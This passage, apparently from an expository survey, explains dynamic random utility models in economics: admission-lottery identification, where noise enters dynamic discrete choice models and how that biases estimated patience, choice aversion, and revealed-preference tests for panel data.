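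P's larger share at school 1 need not violate regularity, since the parents at the two schools may have different tastes. For instance, those who like some other feature of school 2 may also tend to prefer care at home. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) makes the same point about menus that few people face. An option's very high share in such a menu may mostly reflect who ended up with that menu, rather than the preferences of the population.

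Two earlier models avoid the problem by assumption. In Ahn and Sarver (2013), the choice between menus is deterministic, so everyone chooses the same menu. In Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), utilities are independent over time, so the tastes that lead someone to choose a menu do not help predict what she will choose from it. DREU allows tastes to persist and people to differ, so the observer must control for past choices before testing regularity.

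For parents who chose school 1, this means comparing their choices from {H, P, S} with the choices they would make from {H, P}, a menu they never face. Frick and colleagues call this problem limited observability. The theory of single choices assumes that the observer sees choices from every menu, but in a decision tree each history leads to only a few later menus. Without more information, the observer couldn't check most of the single-choice conditions after a given history.

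Regularity alone narrows the range of the missing shares. Parents at school 1 who choose P when S is available would also choose P without S, so at least 30% would choose P from {H, P}. By the same reasoning, at least 10% would choose H, so at most 90% would choose P. The exact share depends on what the 60% who choose S would choose instead. If half of all parents choose each school, between 25% and 55% of all parents would choose P from {H, P}.

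*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* derives the tightest possible bounds for a general version of this problem. Besides the choice shares, it uses how often each menu occurs, which most data sets already record. The method treats the bounds as a transportation problem, in which each preference type is a supply of people and each observed pair of a menu and a choice is a demand for them. A type can supply people to a pair only if those people would make that choice from that menu. The method also gives bounds for menus that never appear in the data. The bounds can be wide, however, as they are for the parents.

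### What an admission lottery reveals

Many schools admit children by lottery when they have too few places. Suppose an application to school 1 succeeds with probability λ, and unsuccessful applicants must send their child to school 2, where they choose from {H, P}. Their choices can fill the gap in the data if they have the same tastes as parents who would choose school 1 if admission were certain.

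Under expected utility they do. A parent applies if λ times the value of school 1 plus 1 − λ times the value of school 2 exceeds the value of school 2, which is true exactly when she prefers school 1. In general, for any lotteries p₀ and r₀ in A₀ and any other lottery q₀,

λU₀(p₀) + (1 − λ)U₀(q₀) ≥ λU₀(r₀) + (1 − λ)U₀(q₀) if and only if U₀(p₀) ≥ U₀(r₀).

Choosing the mixture that contains p₀ therefore reveals exactly what choosing p₀ itself would reveal. This gives the simple form of linear history independence:

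ρ₁(·; A₁ | A₀, p₀) = ρ₁(·; A₁ | λA₀ + (1 − λ){q₀}, λp₀ + (1 − λ)q₀),

for any λ above 0 and up to 1, provided that A₁ can follow both histories. For the schools, it requires successful applicants to choose from {H, P, S} just as parents do who were certain of a place at school 1, with 10%, 30% and 60% for H, P and S.

When A₁ can't follow the original history, Frick and colleagues use the right-hand side to define the missing choice probabilities. They pick a lottery q₀ that can lead to A₁, mix it into the first menu, and observe what people choose when A₁ comes up. In the school example, p₀ is school 1, q₀ is school 2 and A₁ is {H, P}. If 65% of unsuccessful applicants choose P, the observer infers that 65% of parents at school 1 would choose P if they had only H and P. Adding S would then lower P from 65% to 30% and H from 35% to 10%, so regularity holds. The 20% share of P among parents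 who chose school 2 outright is irrelevant to this comparison.

If only 20% of unsuccessful applicants chose P, the violation would be real, because this time the 20% and the 30% would come from parents with the same revealed tastes. No DREU model could produce both shares.

Under linear history independence, this linear extrapolation gives the same answer whichever λ and q₀ the observer uses, as it must to be useful. Frick and colleagues prove this in their supplement. Suppose q₀ and q₀′ can both lead to A₁, and one observer mixes p₀ half and half with q₀ while another mixes it half and half with q₀′. The first observer can then mix in q₀′ with weight one third, and the second can mix in q₀ with weight one third. Both arrive at a lottery that gives p₀, q₀ and q₀′ equal chances, from a menu in which the other options have changed in the same way. By linear history independence, this last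 step changes neither observer's predictions, so their predictions must have been the same before it.

With real schools, the inference also requires that attending a school doesn't change parents' tastes for care. If school 2 is close to home, an unsuccessful applicant may find care at home easier than she would have at school 1, so her choice from {H, P} is a poor guide to what she would have chosen at school 1. Applying may also take effort, so when the chance of success is small, parents with only a mild preference for school 1 may not apply. The applicants will then have stronger preferences for it than the parents who would choose it outright. Economists already use admission lotteries to estimate how schools affect test scores. Frick and colleagues propose using the same randomness to infer choices that no one could observe directly.

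### Mixing in a menu

In the simple form, everyone gets the same q₀ if the original choice doesn't count. The full axiom allows the agent to choose this fallback too, from a menu B₀. She then chooses from λA₀ + (1 − λ)B₀, which contains every mixture of a lottery from A₀ with one from B₀. Her choice reveals something about her preferences over B₀ as well, so the observer has to average over the fallbacks:

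ρ₁(·; A₁ | A₀, p₀) = the average of ρ₁(·; A₁ | λA₀ + (1 − λ)B₀, λp₀ + (1 − λ)q₀) over all q₀ in B₀,

where each q₀ has a weight proportional to the share of people who choose its mixture with p₀.

Suppose shoppers choose one of two brands of milk, x and y, and one of two breads, v and w, and a coin toss decides whether they receive the milk or the bread they chose. 48% choose x and v, 32% choose x and w, and the rest choose y with one of the breads. The next week, 95% of the people who chose x and v take x from {x, y}, compared with 82.5% of those who chose x and w, so taste in bread helps predict taste in milk. The average for everyone who chose x is (48 × 95% + 32 × 82.5%)/80, or 90%, and it must be the same as if they had chosen only milk. Frick and colleagues point out in the slides that, under expected utility, this is simply the law of total probability.

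### Varying the lottery in the laboratory

Frick and colleagues suggest a direct test of linear history independence. In the first stage, subjects choose between a menu B₁ for certain and a ticket that gives them menu A₁ with probability λ and B₁ otherwise. In the second stage, they choose from the menu they received. The experimenter varies λ across subjects. If linear history independence holds, then among subjects who take the ticket, the share choosing each option from A₁ is the same for every λ, and so is the share choosing each option from B₁.

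Suppose A₁ consists of an apple and a cake, and 70% of ticket holders who receive A₁ choose the cake when λ is 0.9. The axiom predicts 70% when λ is 0.1 as well. The test is less precise at the smaller probability because only about 50 of 500 ticket holders will receive A₁. The standard error of a 70% share is then about 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when λ is 0.9 and about 450 receive A₁.

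Expected utility also implies that the share of subjects who take the ticket doesn't depend on λ. This is the linearity condition for single choices, and either prediction can fail while the other holds. If a lower λ put off some cake lovers and attracted an equal number of apple lovers, the share taking the ticket would stay the same, but fewer of those who took it would later choose the cake.

Existing experiments have used similar designs, including one that Frick and colleagues mention, Toussaert's (2018) study of temptation and self-control. Such experiments usually avoid a certain first-stage option, because people often give extra weight to certainty. That tendency would also make a failed test harder to interpret. Someone who prefers A₁ to B₁ may still refuse the ticket because B₁ is certain, so the people who take the ticket at λ = 0.5 may differ from those who choose A₁ when λ is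 1. The two groups' later choices would then violate linear history independence even if past choices only revealed tastes and had no effect of their own. An experimenter who found such a violation would have to reject DREU, but a dynamic random utility model without expected utility might still fit.

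## Noise on actions and the value of keeping options open

DREU allows an agent to be short-sighted. In a narrower model, Bayesian evolving utility (BEU), she correctly anticipates her own future utilities and values tomorrow's menu by the utility she expects from her best choice in it. She therefore has a preference for flexibility and, except when she is indifferent, never turns down an extra option that she can keep without giving anything up. Many of the models that economists estimate also have agents who maximise a random utility in every period, but they break this rule because they put the noise in a different place.

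### Two formulas for one stopping problem

Frick and colleagues compare the two kinds of noise in a problem with two periods. In period 0 the agent can consume a, and then nothing in period 1, or she can wait and choose from the menu A₁ = {a, b} in period 1. Perhaps b is a new model that isn't in the shops yet. Write v for the average utility of an option and ε for a shock that averages zero, which the agent learns when the period arrives and the observer never sees. The discount factor δ is the weight she puts on next period's utility. Under BEU,

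U₀(a) = v(a) + ε₀(a),

U₀(A₁) = δE[max{v(a) + ε₁(a), v(b) + ε₁(b)}].

The shock ε₀(a) captures how much she is in the mood for option a today. Waiting has no shock of its own because she consumes nothing while she waits.

Dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models are the standard tools for estimating such decisions from data on what people did. Frick and colleagues show that many widely used versions keep the first formula and add a term to the second:

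U₀(A₁) = δE[max{v(a) + ε₁(a), v(b) + ε₁(b)}] + ε₀(A₁).

The new shock applies to waiting itself. In the most common version it is independent of all the other shocks, so it is unrelated to how much she will enjoy a or b. Frick and colleagues call this a shock to actions, as opposed to a shock to consumption, where an action is a pair of today's consumption and tomorrow's menu. In BEU, any two actions with the same consumption today have the same shock, whereas in the common DDC model every action has its own.

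When all outcomes are certain, both models are special cases of dynamic random expected utility (DREU). An agent with shocks to actions can therefore violate BEU even though her utilities follow a stable random process.

### Choosing the smaller menu

Suppose the agent's consumption today is fixed and she chooses only tomorrow's menu, {y} or {y, z}. A BEU agent takes the larger menu. Proposition 1 of Frick and colleagues shows that an agent with independent shocks to actions sometimes takes the smaller one, though less than half the time.

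With the Gumbel shocks behind the logit rule, shifted so that they average zero, one can calculate how often. If the noise scale is 1, the expected utility of the best option is

E[max{v(y) + ε(y), v(z) + ε(z)}] = ln(e^v(y) + e^v(z)).

Let y and z both have an average utility of v. The larger menu is then worth v + ln 2, or about v + 0.693, because the higher of two shocks averages 0.693 although each one averages zero. The smaller menu is worth only v. With a discount factor of 0.9, the larger menu is ahead by 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624 in today's terms. But each menu also has its own shock today, so the choice between them follows the logit rule too:

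P({y}) = 1/(1 + e^0.624) ≈ 0.349.

The agent picks the smaller menu about 35% of the time. If the shocks applied only to consumption, the larger menu would still lead by 0.624 and she would always choose it.

When the options are equally good, the agent picks the smaller menu 35% of the time at any noise scale, because the larger menu's lead grows in proportion to the noise. If z is better than y by one unit on average, she picks the smaller menu 13% of the time at a noise scale of 0.5, 23% at a scale of 1 and 29% at a scale of 2. Over the same range, the larger menu's lead rises from 0.96 to 1.75, so the extra option becomes more valuable to her. She still gives it up more often, because the shocks to the choice between menus grow faster than the lead.

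Frick and colleagues prove this increase for any independent shocks that can take every value, provided that the extra option is better on average. If z is instead one unit worse than y, the logit agent's probability of picking the smaller menu falls from 43% at a scale of 1 to 39% at a scale of 2.

### Deciding early for no gain

One might excuse the 35% as noise around a sensible preference, since the agent still picks the larger menu more often than not. Proposition 2 describes a case where this excuse fails. A student has offers from two PhD programmes, y and z, which start in period 2. In period 0 she chooses whether to decide between them in period 1, before the programmes' visit days, or in period 2, after them. She will attend the visit days either way, and she loses nothing by waiting.

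Except in a tie, a BEU student waits because she can then choose with more information. If the offers are equally good on average and she learns her taste shocks in period 2, deciding early is worth 0.81v and deciding late is worth 0.81(v + 0.693), so she gains 0.56 by waiting.

With shocks to actions, the calculation for an early decision starts in period 1, when she has two actions, committing to y and committing to z. Each is worth 0.9v plus its own shock, and the better of the two is worth 0.9v + 0.693 on average. Seen from period 0, the early decision is worth

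0.9 × (0.9v + 0.693) = 0.81v + 0.624.

If she decides late, she has only one action in period 1, whose shock averages zero. Her choice in period 2 is worth v + 0.693, which comes to

0.9² × (v + 0.693) = 0.81v + 0.561

in period 0. Deciding early is ahead by about 0.062, so she does it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.062), or 51.6%.

The student gets nothing sooner by deciding early, but in the model she receives the higher of two shocks whenever she chooses between two actions, and an impatient agent wants that bonus as soon as possible. With n equally good offers, deciding early has an advantage of δ(1 − δ) ln n, so a student with a hundred offers would decide early 60% of the time. With two offers she would do so 51.6% of the time, and an observer would need about 8,000 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. Distinguishing the model from BEU is much easier,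 because a BEU student who isn't indifferent never decides early.

When the offers are equally good, more noise again leaves the probability of deciding early unchanged. If one offer is better by one unit, the student decides early 50.9% of the time at a noise scale of 0.5 and 51.5% at a scale of 2. According to Proposition 2, this probability is always above one half and rises with the noise whenever the offers differ in average value.

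The result also holds in two common extensions of the model, one that adds permanent differences between people and one that lets shocks within a period be imperfectly correlated.

### How the wrong model misjudges patience

Where the noise enters also affects what an observer infers from the stopping problem. Both models make the same predictions about choices between a and b in period 1, so they give the same estimate of v(a) − v(b). But in period 0, the DDC model has two shocks where BEU has one, and the extra shock pulls the predicted shares towards an even split. The DDC model can match the actual shares only with an exaggerated difference in value between stopping and waiting, and the discount factor is the only parameter left to adjust.

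Suppose BEU is true with δ = 0.6, and the shocks are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Let a and b both have an average utility of zero. In period 1, the menu A₁ is worth 0.564, the average of the higher of two such shocks. Its discounted value in period 0 is 0.6 × 0.564 = 0.339. The agent waits whenever her shock for a is below 0.339, which is 63% of the time. In the DDC model, she waits whenever the difference between two shocks is below the discounted value of A₁. This difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the model predicts that she waits 63% of the time only if the discounted value is √2 × 0.339 = 0.479. An observer who fits the DDC model will therefore estimate δ as 0.479/0.564 = 0.85 and conclude that the agent is far more patient than she is.

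The error goes the other way if people usually stop. If a is better than b by one unit and everything else is as before, the agent takes a immediately 61% of the time, and the DDC model's estimate is 0.50 instead of 0.6.

Frick and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that, when shocks have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, the estimate is too high if people wait more than half the time and too low if they wait less than that. For skewed shocks, such as Gumbel shocks, they prove this in their supplement only when the share of people who wait is close enough to 0 or 1. With Gumbel shocks, the switch between too high and too low comes when about 65% of people take a immediately.

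The bias also depends on assuming that waiting has no shock of its own. If consuming nothing for a period is pleasant on some days and unpleasant on others, BEU has a second shock in period 0 too, and the two models coincide in this problem. Frick and colleagues leave open how large the bias is in real data.

### Why economists put noise on actions

Most estimation methods choose the parameters that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the whole data set. For independent choices, this is the product of their individual probabilities. If BEU gives probability zero to even one observed choice, such as one person's choice of a smaller menu, the likelihood is zero for all parameter values and the method can't rank them. If independent shocks to actions can take every value, every action has a positive probability, which prevents this problem. Fudenberg and Strzalecki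 (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, also cite McFadden's (1973) argument that a zero probability is indistinguishable in data from a very small positive one.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki also argue that shocks to consumption can make behaviour implausibly regular. Suppose an agent chooses x over y 51% of the time when she consumes her choice immediately. If she instead chooses one period ahead, before she knows her taste shocks, and these are independent over time, she can compare only the averages, so she chooses x every time. With shocks to actions and a discount factor of 0.9, she chooses x 50.9% of the time. They find the jump from 51% to 100% hard to believe, since shoppers who buy tins of tuna to eat later, for example, don't all buy the same size. A model in which people gradually learn their future tastes would avoid the jump, but it rarely has a simple formula and takes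 much more computation.

Shocks to actions make choices between distant rewards more random, because the agent discounts the rewards but not the shocks. With δ = 0.9, someone who picks the better of two immediate rewards 88% of the time would pick it 67% of the time if she had to choose ten periods ahead, and about 50% of the time if she had to choose fifty periods ahead.

Frick and colleagues reply that economists can often do without shocks to actions. In the stopping problem, BEU already gives every course of action a positive probability, and Pakes (1986) estimated an early special case of BEU, a model of patent renewal. Where BEU assigns zero probability to some courses of action, they suggest a weighted mixture of both kinds of shock. The estimated weight on shocks to actions would measure how far people depart from BEU, whereas the common DDC model assumes a large departure. They consider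 that assumption hardest to justify when the agents are profit-maximising firms.

### Dynamic logit with choice aversion

Fudenberg and Strzalecki keep the independent logit shocks to actions but subtract a penalty for the size of a menu. If U(x) is the utility of x before its shock, a menu A with n options is worth

ln(Σ e^U(x)) − κ ln n, with the sum over all x in A.

κ measures choice aversion, and κ = 0 gives the usual dynamic logit model. A menu of n options with equal utility v is worth v + (1 − κ) ln n, so κ = 1 cancels the bonus for having more options. In the two examples with equal options, an agent with κ = 1 picks the smaller menu half the time and decides early half the time. With κ = 2, those rates are 65% and 48%.

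The penalty therefore can't produce an agent who usually keeps her options open and also usually postpones her decision. When the options are equally good, she usually keeps them open only if κ is below 1 and usually postpones only if κ is above 1. Frick and colleagues raise this as an objection to the model. Fudenberg and Strzalecki think it is reasonable either to like or to dislike large menus. They would sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to a menu with that option and several awful ones, because choosing takes effort and people make mistakes. They knew of no evidence on how common each combination of attitudes to menu size and timing is.

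An observer can learn about κ by comparing how an agent chooses between menus with how she later chooses from them. Suppose tomorrow she would choose x 43% of the time from {x, y, z}, and y and z about 29% each. If κ = 0, she favours the menu with the larger total share, so she picks {y, z} over {x} more often than not. If κ = 1, she favours the menu with the higher average share, which is {x}. Her preference switches from {y, z} to {x} when κ rises above about 0.42.

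The same trade-off arises with a magazine subscription, which saves a reader from deciding about each issue. If she would otherwise skip a fifth of the issues, and the subscription offers no discount, the model predicts that she will usually subscribe when κ is above 0.32.

### Anticipating one's own mistakes

Some economists interpret the shocks in dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models as mistakes. Frick and colleagues object that the formula for the value of waiting doesn't fit this interpretation. The formula averages the highest available utility, shocks included, so an agent whose shocks were mistakes would be counting future mistakes as benefits.

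Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, gives a model in which the agent treats them as errors. She has a fixed true utility function U but doesn't always choose the best option. An increasing function φ turns each option's utility into a propensity to choose it:

ρ(p; A) = φ(U(p)) / Σ φ(U(q)), with the sum over all q in A.

She knows how often she makes each mistake, so she values a menu at the average true utility of what she will actually choose:

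U(A) = Σ ρ(p; A) U(p), with the sum over all p in A.

If φ is the exponential function, her choices from a single menu follow the logit rule, and an observer can't tell from them whether her tastes fluctuate or she makes mistakes. Her choices between menus can distinguish the two. If a good option is worth 1 and a poor one 0, she picks the good option from {good, poor} 73% of the time. If the shocks are changes in taste, this menu is worth ln(e + 1), or 1.31, which is more than the 1 she gets from the good option alone. If the shocks are mistakes, the menu is worth only 0.73, so she does better with the good option alone. She chooses it only 57% of the time because she also makes mistakes when choosing between menus.

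In Ke's model, even improving an option can make a menu worse. Suppose the better option is worth 3 and the worse one improves from 0 to 1. The agent now picks the worse option 12% of the time instead of 5%, and the menu's value falls from 2.86 to 2.76. Ke shows that this can happen in any model of mistakes that includes logit as a special case.

The model also allows the rate of mistakes to depend on how good the options are. Someone might choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 90% of the time, but an option worth 101 over one worth 100 only 60% of the time. Logit rules this out because it gives the same odds whenever the difference in utility is the same. Ke measures proneness to error by φ/φ′, the ratio of the propensity function to its slope. Under logit, this ratio is constant and equals the noise scale.

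Ke's main axiom suggests an experiment in which the experimenter records how often a subject chooses each option from each menu, then builds a lottery for each menu that gives every outcome with the same probability as her choices do. For the menu {good, poor}, the lottery gives the good option 73% of the time. If she correctly anticipates her mistakes and cares only about outcomes, she must choose between the menus with the same probabilities as between the corresponding lotteries. If she favours the menus instead, she may value being able to choose later because her tastes really fluctuate, or she may overestimate how well she will choose.

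## Conditions for finite menus and panels of choices

The axioms for lotteries assume that an observer can mix any two menus in any proportion and see what people choose. A household panel or an experiment includes only a few menus, often with no lotteries in them, and each person faces one menu per period. Kashaev and colleagues designed the dynamic random utility model (DRUM) for such data.

### Choice paths and preference profiles

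A choice path lists what a person picks from the menus on her menu path. For each menu path, the observer records the share of people who follow each choice path. Write P(x, y; A, B) for the share who pick x from A in period 1 and y from B in period 2. The panel fits DRUM if some distribution μ over sequences of utility functions satisfies

P(x, y; A, B) = μ(U₁ ranks x highest in A and U₂ ranks y highest in B)

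for every choice path on every menu path. The utility functions have no ties, and μ must be the same for all menu paths.

Only the rankings matter here, and a finite set of options has finitely many rankings. Suppose there are three options and people choose between two at a time. In the matrix A below, each column represents one of the six possible rankings, and a 1 marks each choice a person with that ranking would make.

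| Choice | x>y>z | x>z>y | y>x>z | y>z>x | z>x>y | z>y>x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from {x, y} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y from {x, y} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x from {x, z} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z from {x, z} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y from {y, z} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z from {y, z} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Over two periods, a preference profile consists of one ranking for each period. Under DRUM, any ranking can follow any other, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 profiles. The matrix for two periods is the Kronecker product A ⊗ A, whose entries are the products of an entry for period 1 and an entry for period 2. It has a column for each profile and a row for each choice path. There are also 36 rows, because there are nine menu paths with four choice paths each. An entry in this matrix is 1 if the profile produces both choices on the path, and 0 otherwise. For example,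 the profile with x > y > z in period 1 and z > y > x in period 2 has a 1 in the row for choosing x from {x, y} and then z from {y, z}.

Let ρ be the column of all 36 joint probabilities. The panel fits DRUM if and only if there is a column ν of 36 weights with

ρ = (A ⊗ A)ν and ν ≥ 0.

The weights are the shares of people with each profile. They automatically sum to one, because every profile produces exactly one of the four choice paths on any menu path. Finding such weights, or showing that none exist, is a linear programming problem. If the panel lacks some menu paths, the observer deletes their rows. Shares from a real sample contain sampling error, so a statistical version of the test is needed.

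The matrix grows quickly with the number of periods. Three options give 216 profiles over three periods and about 60 million over ten. Kashaev and colleagues point out that only the matrix for each period needs to be worked out separately, since the Kronecker product of these matrices gives the full one.

### Stability of marginals

Suppose an experimenter randomly gives one group the menu {x, y} in period 1 and another group the menu {x, z}. Everyone then faces {x, y} in period 2. In the first group, half choose x and half choose y in period 1. In period 2, 90% of those who chose x and 30% of those who chose y choose x, so the group's overall share is

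0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

In the second group, half choose x and half choose z. In period 2, x gets 90% of those who chose x and 70% of those who chose z:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8.

Each group's choices fit DRUM on their own, since a single menu path can't refute it. Together they don't fit. The two groups come from one population and face the same menu in period 2, so if the first menu had no effect on tastes, the same share should choose x in both. This condition is the stability of marginals. For two periods, it requires that

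Σ P(x, y; A, B), with the sum over all x in A, is the same for every first menu A,

and likewise that the distribution of first choices is the same for every second menu. With more periods, the joint distribution of choices in all the other periods must not depend on the menu in any one period.

Stability allows strong history dependence. If 30% of those in the second group who chose z had later chosen x, the overall share choosing x would have been 60%, as in the first group, even though past choices would still have been very informative about later ones.

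*Dynamic Random Choice* (Li, 2022) needs only half of this condition. It starts from the probability of each choice given the history so far, so by construction first-period choices can't depend on a later menu. An observer then only has to check that past menus have no effect.

Outside an experiment, menus may not be random. Kashaev and colleagues note that the assumption behind stability may be unrealistic when consumers can save, because consumers then choose how much to spend in each period. To cover this case, they extend the model with a utility function over both the goods and the money spent on them, and require that its distribution not depend on prices.

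A more general condition covers stability and everything else that DRUM implies. Kashaev and Aguiar (2022), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models*, stated it for consumer budgets and called it the axiom of dynamic stochastic revealed preference. It requires that, for any finite list of choice paths, each with its menu path and with repetitions allowed, the sum of their probabilities not exceed the largest number of entries in the list that any one preference profile would produce.

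In the example, one list consists of the two paths in the second group that end in x and the two paths in the first group that end in y. Their probabilities add up to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. But every profile produces exactly one of these four paths. If it ranks x above y in period 2, it produces one of the two that end in x, and otherwise one of the two that end in y. The sum can therefore be at most 1. The axiom holds exactly when non-negative weights exist, but it covers infinitely many lists, so looking for the weights is easier in practice.

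Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick (2024), in *Correlated choice*, study pairs of choices, which may come from two people or from one person at two dates, and assume that the observer sees every combination of menus. They prove that stability, which they call marginality, holds exactly when some weights on pairs of rankings, possibly negative, reproduce the data. All further restrictions in DRUM therefore come from requiring that no weight be negative.

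The popular logit rule can be applied to whole choice paths, so that each pair of choices has a fixed weight and a probability proportional to that weight. Chambers and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies stability only if the choices in the two periods are statistically independent. It therefore can't describe tastes that persist from one period to the next without also making later choices depend on past menus. For example, the two-brand shoppers might have weights of 72 for buying x twice, 8 for x then y, 12 for y then x and 8 for y twice. If both brands are available in both periods, 84% buy x in period 2. If only x is available in period 1, the rule gives 72/80, or 90%, which violates stability.

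### Applying the triangle condition twice

To extend the triangle condition to two periods, consider the quantity

t = 1[x > y] + 1[y > z] − 1[x > z],

where each bracket is 1 if the ranking has that preference and 0 if it doesn't. It equals 1 for the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, and 0 for the other three. The average of t across people is the left-hand side of the triangle condition, and it can't be negative.

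Over two periods, each person has a t for each ranking in her profile. The product of the two is also 0 or 1, so its average can't be negative either. Write P(xy, yz) for the share who choose x from {x, y} and then y from {y, z}, and so on. Multiplying out the product gives a dynamic triangle condition:

P(xy, xy) + P(xy, yz) − P(xy, xz)
+ P(yz, xy) + P(yz, yz) − P(yz, xz)
− P(xz, xy) − P(xz, yz) + P(xz, xz) ≥ 0.

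The left-hand side is the share of people who have one of the three rankings with t = 1 in both periods.

This condition can fail even when the choices in each period look fine on their own. Suppose that people split evenly on every pair in both periods, whatever the menu in the other period, and that the joint shares are as follows.

| First choice | then x from {x, y} | then y from {y, z} | then x from {x, z} |
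|---|---|---|---|
| x from {x, y} | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| y from {y, z} | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| x from {x, z} | 30% | 30% | 20% |

Stability holds because every overall share is 50%. The static triangle condition also holds in each period, and in period 2 it holds within each group of people who made the same first choice. For example, of those who first choose x from {x, y}, 40% later choose x over y, 40% choose y over z and 60% choose x over z. These shares satisfy the condition because 40% + 40% is more than 60%.

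We can now apply the triangle condition within each row. The people who choose x over y in period 1 and have a ranking with t = 1 in period 2 make up 20 + 20 − 30 = 10% of the population. Another 10% choose y over z in period 1 and have a ranking with t = 1 in period 2. For those who choose x over z in period 1, the share is 30 + 30 − 20 = 40%. But everyone who prefers x to z in period 1 must also prefer x to y or y to z, so this share can be at most 10 + 10 = 20%. No process of rankings therefore fits the panel, although it passes tests applied separately to each period or to each group with the same history.

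Pooling the periods into one cross-section can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose everyone chooses x from {x, y} in period 1, y from {y, z} in period 2 and z from {x, z} in period 3. DRUM fits these choices because it allows tastes to change between periods. If an analyst ignores the dates and treats the three choices as coming from a single distribution of rankings, the choices violate the triangle condition as badly as possible. Kashaev and colleagues warn about pooling, which is common when researchers need more variation in budgets than one period provides.

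### D-monotonicity

In household data, people choose how to divide a budget, so the possible purchases form a continuum. Kashaev and colleagues cut each budget line where it crosses the other budget lines of the same period and call the pieces patches. Under the usual assumptions about demand, only the share of people choosing from each patch matters for testing DRUM.

Suppose shoppers buy milk and bread and face one of two budgets in each period. Milk is relatively cheap under one and relatively expensive under the other, and the two budget lines cross. The crossing divides each line into a milk-heavy part and a bread-heavy part. A shopper with a fixed ranking can buy a milk-heavy bundle under both budgets, a bread-heavy bundle under both, or more of whichever good is relatively cheap. She can't buy a bread-heavy bundle when milk is cheap and a milk-heavy bundle when milk is expensive, because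 each time she would be rejecting the other bundle even though it costs less than the one she buys.

In a single period, the share who buy milk-heavy must therefore be at least as large when milk is cheap as when it is expensive, and the difference equals the share of price followers. Suppose that in each period 60% buy milk-heavy when milk is cheap and 40% when it is expensive, regardless of prices in the other period, and that the following shares buy milk-heavy in both periods.

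| | Milk cheap in period 2 | Milk dear in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Milk cheap in period 1 | 35% | 30% |
| Milk dear in period 1 | 30% | 20% |

The first column implies that 5% of shoppers follow prices in period 1 and buy the milk-heavy bundle in period 2 when milk is cheap. The second implies that 10% follow prices in period 1 and buy the milk-heavy bundle in period 2 even when milk is expensive. But anyone who buys that bundle when milk is expensive would also buy it when milk is cheap, so the second figure can't be larger than the first.

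D-monotonicity rules this out. It requires that replacing a patch on a choice path with one that dominates it, as the milk-heavy patch does when milk is cheap, never lowers the path's probability. It also requires this increase to be at least as large when the patch in another period is the dominant one. In the example,

(35 − 30) − (30 − 20) = −5,

but this number should be the percentage of shoppers who follow prices in both periods. With more periods, the condition applies to differences of differences of differences, and so on. Kashaev and colleagues prove that, with two crossing budgets per period, a panel fits DRUM if and only if it satisfies stability and D-monotonicity, for any number of goods and periods.

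The condition also limits how many people may appear to contradict themselves. Suppose the same two budgets recur, and some shoppers choose the milk-heavy bundle when milk is expensive and then the bread-heavy bundle when milk is cheap. No fixed utility function allows this, but DRUM does, provided the share of shoppers who do it is no larger than the share who choose the milk-heavy bundle when milk is cheap and then the bread-heavy bundle when milk is expensive. In the example, these shares are 10% and 30%. With older measures of irrationality, such as Afriat's efficiency index, the analyst must choose how large a deviation to tolerate, whereas here the limit depends on how the rest of the population behaves.

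### When every menu is available

If the observer sees all menus, the Block–Marschak inequalities can be extended in the same way as the triangle condition. For options x in A and y in B, the joint version requires

Σ Σ (−1)^(|A′∖A| + |B′∖B|) P(x, y; A′, B′) ≥ 0,

where the sums run over all first menus A′ that contain A and all second menus B′ that contain B. Under DRUM, this is the share of people for whom x beats the rest of A and loses to everything outside A in period 1, while y does the same with B in period 2.

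With three options, these inequalities are simple. A person chooses x from {x, y} but not from {x, y, z} only if her ranking is z > x > y. The share with this ranking is therefore the difference between x's shares in the two menus, and the other five rankings work in the same way. For two periods, taking the difference twice, once for each period, gives the share with each of the 36 profiles. Li proves that, when every period has three options, a panel fits the model if and only if it satisfies stability and all shares calculated this way are non-negative.

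Li also gives an example of how the condition connects different histories. Suppose half of the people choose y from {y, z}, and a quarter choose y from {x, y, z}. The remaining quarter must have the ranking x > y > z. Suppose also that, in the next period, none of those who chose y from the pair choose a certain option, while all of those who chose y from the three options choose it. The implied probability for people with the ranking x > y > z is then

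(0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 1)/0.25 = −1.

In the theory with lotteries, an observer could offer a mixed menu to see what such a subgroup chooses, but here the observer can only infer its choices by subtraction.

Panels often lack data on some menus. Kashaev and colleagues treat the missing choice shares as unknowns and check whether any values for them would satisfy the inequalities.

### When different populations look the same

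The joint inequalities work for three options because the shares in each period determine how many people have each ranking. If the same shares can come from different distributions of rankings, the inequalities can miss a violation.

This can happen when people see three options only in pairs. Suppose people again split evenly on every pair in each period, and their second choices always agree with the ranking in the last column.

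| First menu | First choice | Ranking behind the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | y > x > z |
| {x, y} | y | z > x > y |
| {y, z} | y | z > x > y |
| {y, z} | z | y > x > z |
| {x, z} | x | x > z > y |
| {x, z} | z | y > z > x |

Everyone ranks x in the middle after a first menu of {x, y} or {y, z}, and first or last after {x, z}. The first menu has changed people's tastes, so DRUM fails. But the observer sees only one second choice from each person, and an even mixture of y > x > z and z > x > y gives the same 50–50 split on every pair as an even mixture of x > z > y and y > z > x. The panel satisfies stability and every dynamic triangle condition.

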